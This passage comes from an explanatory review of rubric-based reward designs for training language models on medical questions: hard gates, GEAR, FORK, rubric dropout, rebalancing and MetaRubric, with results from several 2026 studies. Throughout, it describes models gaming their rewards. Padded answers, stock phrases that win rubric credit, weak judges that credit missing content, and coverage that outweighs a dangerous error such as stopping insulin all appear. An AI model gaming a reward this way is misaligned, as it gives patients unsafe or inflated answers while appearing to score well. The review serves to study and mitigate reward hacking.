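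A simpler use of rubrics did better than any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same model to imitate published example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the model's HealthBench score was level with ProRubric's. However, it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. If stronger models wrote the examples, part of the gain probably comes from imitating those models. Still, using the rubric to choose examples seems to have done less damage than training a model to maximise its rubric score.

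### Gates and the cost of a wrong verdict

A stricter option is a gate, which takes away the whole reward when an answer fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by zero if an answer clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) does the same with criteria written to block known tricks:

reward = weighted sum × v_1 × v_2 × …

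Each v is 1 if the answer respects a constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so one violation makes the whole reward 0. An answer that told a patient to stop insulin would earn nothing, however much advice it also gave about foot care.

A gate that gives zero to any answer judged dangerous can be worthwhile even with a mediocre judge. Suppose a safe answer scores 0.7 on the other criteria and a dangerous one scores 0.8, so the dangerous one always wins without the gate. If the judge catches 70 percent of dangerous answers and wrongly fails 20 percent of safe ones, the safe answer wins 56 percent of the time and loses 30 percent. Both get zero in the remaining 14 percent.

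A judge's mistakes at the gates can give good answers a score of zero. Suppose two answers are both safe, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.5, and both have to pass five gates. If the judge wrongly fails a safe answer at each gate 10 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, each answer passes all five only 59 percent of the time. The worse answer then beats the better one in 24 percent of comparisons, and both get zero in another 17 percent. If the five criteria were ordinary items with 5 percent of the weight each, even five mistakes couldn't erase the better answer's lead of 0.4.

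Real judges can be much less reliable than that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested a criterion that asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. In an ordinary weighted sum, it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, which may be why it helped more than the general criteria that Ryu and colleagues had added. But the training judge failed 54 percent of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and DeepSeek considered 52 percent of a sample of those failures unwarranted. Used as a gate, the criterion would have wrongly cancelled the reward for roughly 28 percent of the untrained model's answers.

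Strict gates can also give every answer in a set the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. When ProRubric put all the criteria into a single group, this happened in about two thirds of the sets of answers compared in training.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, cancels the credit for an answer that contains a listed error. The judge reads the answer and the criterion but never sees the image. This can work if the criterion states what the image shows, as a keyed criterion would. But if the criterion is only a general instruction to avoid describing things that aren't there, the judge would have to guess whether the answer had followed it.

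#### Softer gates between criteria

Some criteria only make sense if another one holds. Credit for using evidence well, for instance, shouldn't count for much if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, map these prerequisites for each rubric before training. Their formula, GEAR, then reduces a criterion's credit according to how likely it is that its prerequisites hold:

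adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the adjusted score for its prerequisite, and λ is the share of the credit kept if the prerequisite fails. If a criterion has several prerequisites, the formula includes one such factor for each. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all. Suppose a judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.3 for factual grounding. If factual grounding is a strong prerequisite, the 0.9 falls to about 0.4. A hard gate would reduce it to zero, and a weighted sum would leave it unchanged.

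| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates between criteria | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

These are averages over three benchmarks and three training runs. Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues had expected this because they regard hard gating as brittle when the judge makes mistakes. However, the benchmarks also score answers with rubrics. In the previous study, the weighted sum raised a rubric-based score while making the answers less appropriate, so GEAR needs a test on criteria or preferences outside its rubrics.

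GEAR also gives the judge no evidence to check facts against. If the judge mistakenly scores the reply 0.9 for factual grounding when it says sugary food causes type 1 diabetes, the criteria that depend on the facts keep over 90 percent of their credit.

### Counting sentences that are wrong or unnecessary

The FORK reward by Ryu and colleagues comes closest to pricing errors directly. It splits an answer into units of about one sentence. A judge decides whether each unit is factually correct and, separately, whether it is necessary. To decide that, the judge matches units to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share, so repetition earns little. The judge sets a minimum amount of credit that a sentence needs. Then:

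precision = units that are both necessary and correct / all units

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

With β at 1, the two count equally and the reward is their harmonic mean. A larger β gives coverage more weight. The table shows the reward for three imagined answers with β at 1.

| Answer | Coverage | Precision | Simple average | FORK reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
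| Long and padded | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Focused | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| One correct sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Coverage alone would rank the padded answer first, whereas FORK ranks the focused one first, as a simple average would. The harmonic mean matters more for the third answer, which contains almost no information but which a simple average would rate almost as highly as the padded one. The same tendency appeared in training, where using a simple average left coverage at 26.2 percent instead of 32.5 and precision only two points higher.

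The next table shows results on medical questions, using the same small model and test as before. GPT-5.4 did the grading.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Wins against the original model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
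| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

With β at 1.25, FORK matched the weighted sum's coverage of 35.8 percent and kept precision at 49.0 percent. This is a much larger improvement than Ryu and colleagues got from adding general criteria or raising the weights of existing ones. Asking the judge which answer it preferred produced almost as many wins as FORK, but five points less coverage.

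FORK restored most of the accuracy lost in training with the weighted sum, but did not improve on the original model. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 before training, 3.77 after training with the weighted sum and 4.81 after training with FORK. The FORK-trained model's advantage over the original came mainly from completeness and safety. It isn't clear how much the check on facts contributed, because no published variant removes only that check and keeps the necessity test.

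The formula also lets greater coverage offset an error. It counts every sentence the same, so a fatal dose lowers the reward no more than a wrong date. For example, a 20-sentence answer that is entirely correct and necessary, with coverage of 0.80, gets a reward of 0.889. Another 20-sentence answer contains one dangerous instruction but has coverage of 0.85, and it gets 0.897. FORK would need a gate or heavier weights for dangerous claims to prevent this, and both have drawbacks.

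Whether a sentence counts as necessary also depends on the rubric. If the rubric's author forgot to include the warning signs of ketoacidosis, a sentence about them doesn't help meet any criterion, so including it lowers the reward.

The judge is told to check each sentence against reliable medical knowledge, but it gets no textbook or search results and has to rely on its training. Ryu and colleagues chose their training judge by comparing its verdicts on 40 answers with the majority view of three leading models. The correlation for factual correctness was 0.70, but this comparison may not reveal mistakes that all the models share. A judge that accepts the sugary-food story would count it as a correct sentence. The judge can also answer "uncertain" when it can't confirm a claim. If such claims count as not correct, as the strict definition suggests, training will also discourage true statements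 that the judge can't confirm.

### Hiding and rebalancing criteria

A different idea is to make the rubric harder to exploit by changing it all the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, hide a random subset of the criteria at each training step:

reward = (m_1 w_1 c_1 + m_2 w_2 c_2 + …) / (m_1 w_1 + m_2 w_2 + …)

As before, w is a criterion's weight and c is the judge's verdict. Each m is 1 if the criterion counts at that step and 0 if it is hidden, and the same subset of criteria applies to all answers to a question. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns points only at steps where that criterion counts.

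GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, scored the answers separately. When half the criteria were hidden, the stronger judge's late-training score for an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 28.2 to 30.1 on the hard part of HealthBench and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Hiding 60 percent lowered the HealthBench score to 27.7. The weaker judge still credited many criteria that the stronger one rejected. In medicine, the rate was 37.2 percent, compared with 40.4 percent when no criteria were hidden.

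Dropout mainly slowed a decline that developers could avoid by stopping training earlier. Without dropout, the model peaked at 31.2 and 67.5 before getting worse, and both peaks are higher than the late scores with dropout. Finding the peak requires occasional checks by the stronger judge, and picking the best of many measurements slightly overstates it. Most settings also had only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences. When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller medical model twice with the same dropout rate, it scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout.

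Dropout doesn't change the average trade-off between criteria. At steps that include the criterion against stopping insulin, two easy mentions can still outweigh it, and at the other steps the dangerous advice isn't penalized. The method seems better suited to discouraging shortcuts that fool a weak judge. A variant that hides near-duplicate criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, which makes sense because a shortcut keeps earning points if a second copy of its criterion remains.

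Another approach is to try to correct the effective weights. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a judge's average scores for answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. They then used the true labels to rescale the scores so that the gap was the same for every criterion, which should have given equally weighted criteria equal influence.

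The rankings mostly got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. This is partly because widening a narrow gap also magnifies the judge's mistakes, as it would for the grader who gave nearly every diabetes reply a 3 for correctness. Fan and colleagues got better results with a formula that limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. But they define the right order by the number of criteria an answer meets, so they assume that better answers meet more criteria.

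### Revising the rubric during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from judges' tendency to credit content that an answer doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. LLM judges had similar trouble noticing facts missing from consultation notes.

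Their judge therefore gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. A second limit applies to the whole answer:

reward = min(weighted sum of credits, support for the answer's claims overall) × (1 + Q) / 2

Q is the lowest of the scores for relevance, coherence and concision. If an answer scores 0.8 on the criteria but 0.3 for how well its claims are supported, its reward can't exceed 0.3, however much it covers. This limits how far coverage can offset errors, provided the judge recognises unsupported claims.

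Between stages of training, the method raises the weights of the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, but limits the increases so that a minor point can't outweigh an essential one. It also rewords ambiguous criteria. For example, it could change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a passing remark about regional differences no longer satisfies the criterion. A revision takes effect only if it preserves the original requirement and makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers.

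Qwen3-4B trained with the new reward scored 78.4 percent on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, compared with 72.4 percent after ordinary training. Its accuracy score on the hard HealthBench questions rose from 10.6 to 13.0. But Dr. GRPO, a different training algorithm without the new reward, reached 76.6 and 13.3, so much of the gain may be achievable without changing the rubric.

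The revised rubric was also no better by itself. A fresh model trained on the final version scored 9.0 on HealthBench, lower than the 10.6 from the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest the revisions help because they follow the model's changing mistakes. That is possible, but each setting had only one run, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

MetaRubric adds some evidence to the grading. On PubMedQA, the judge has the abstract to check claims against. For HealthBench, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from the benchmark's reference answers and annotations, and a small separate model answers them using only the trained model's reply. If the reply omits a fact or gets it wrong, the small model will probably choose the wrong option, however the judge rates the prose. But the questions cover only facts in the reference material, so a reply can supply every correct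 answer and still contain a false claim that the questions don't cover.
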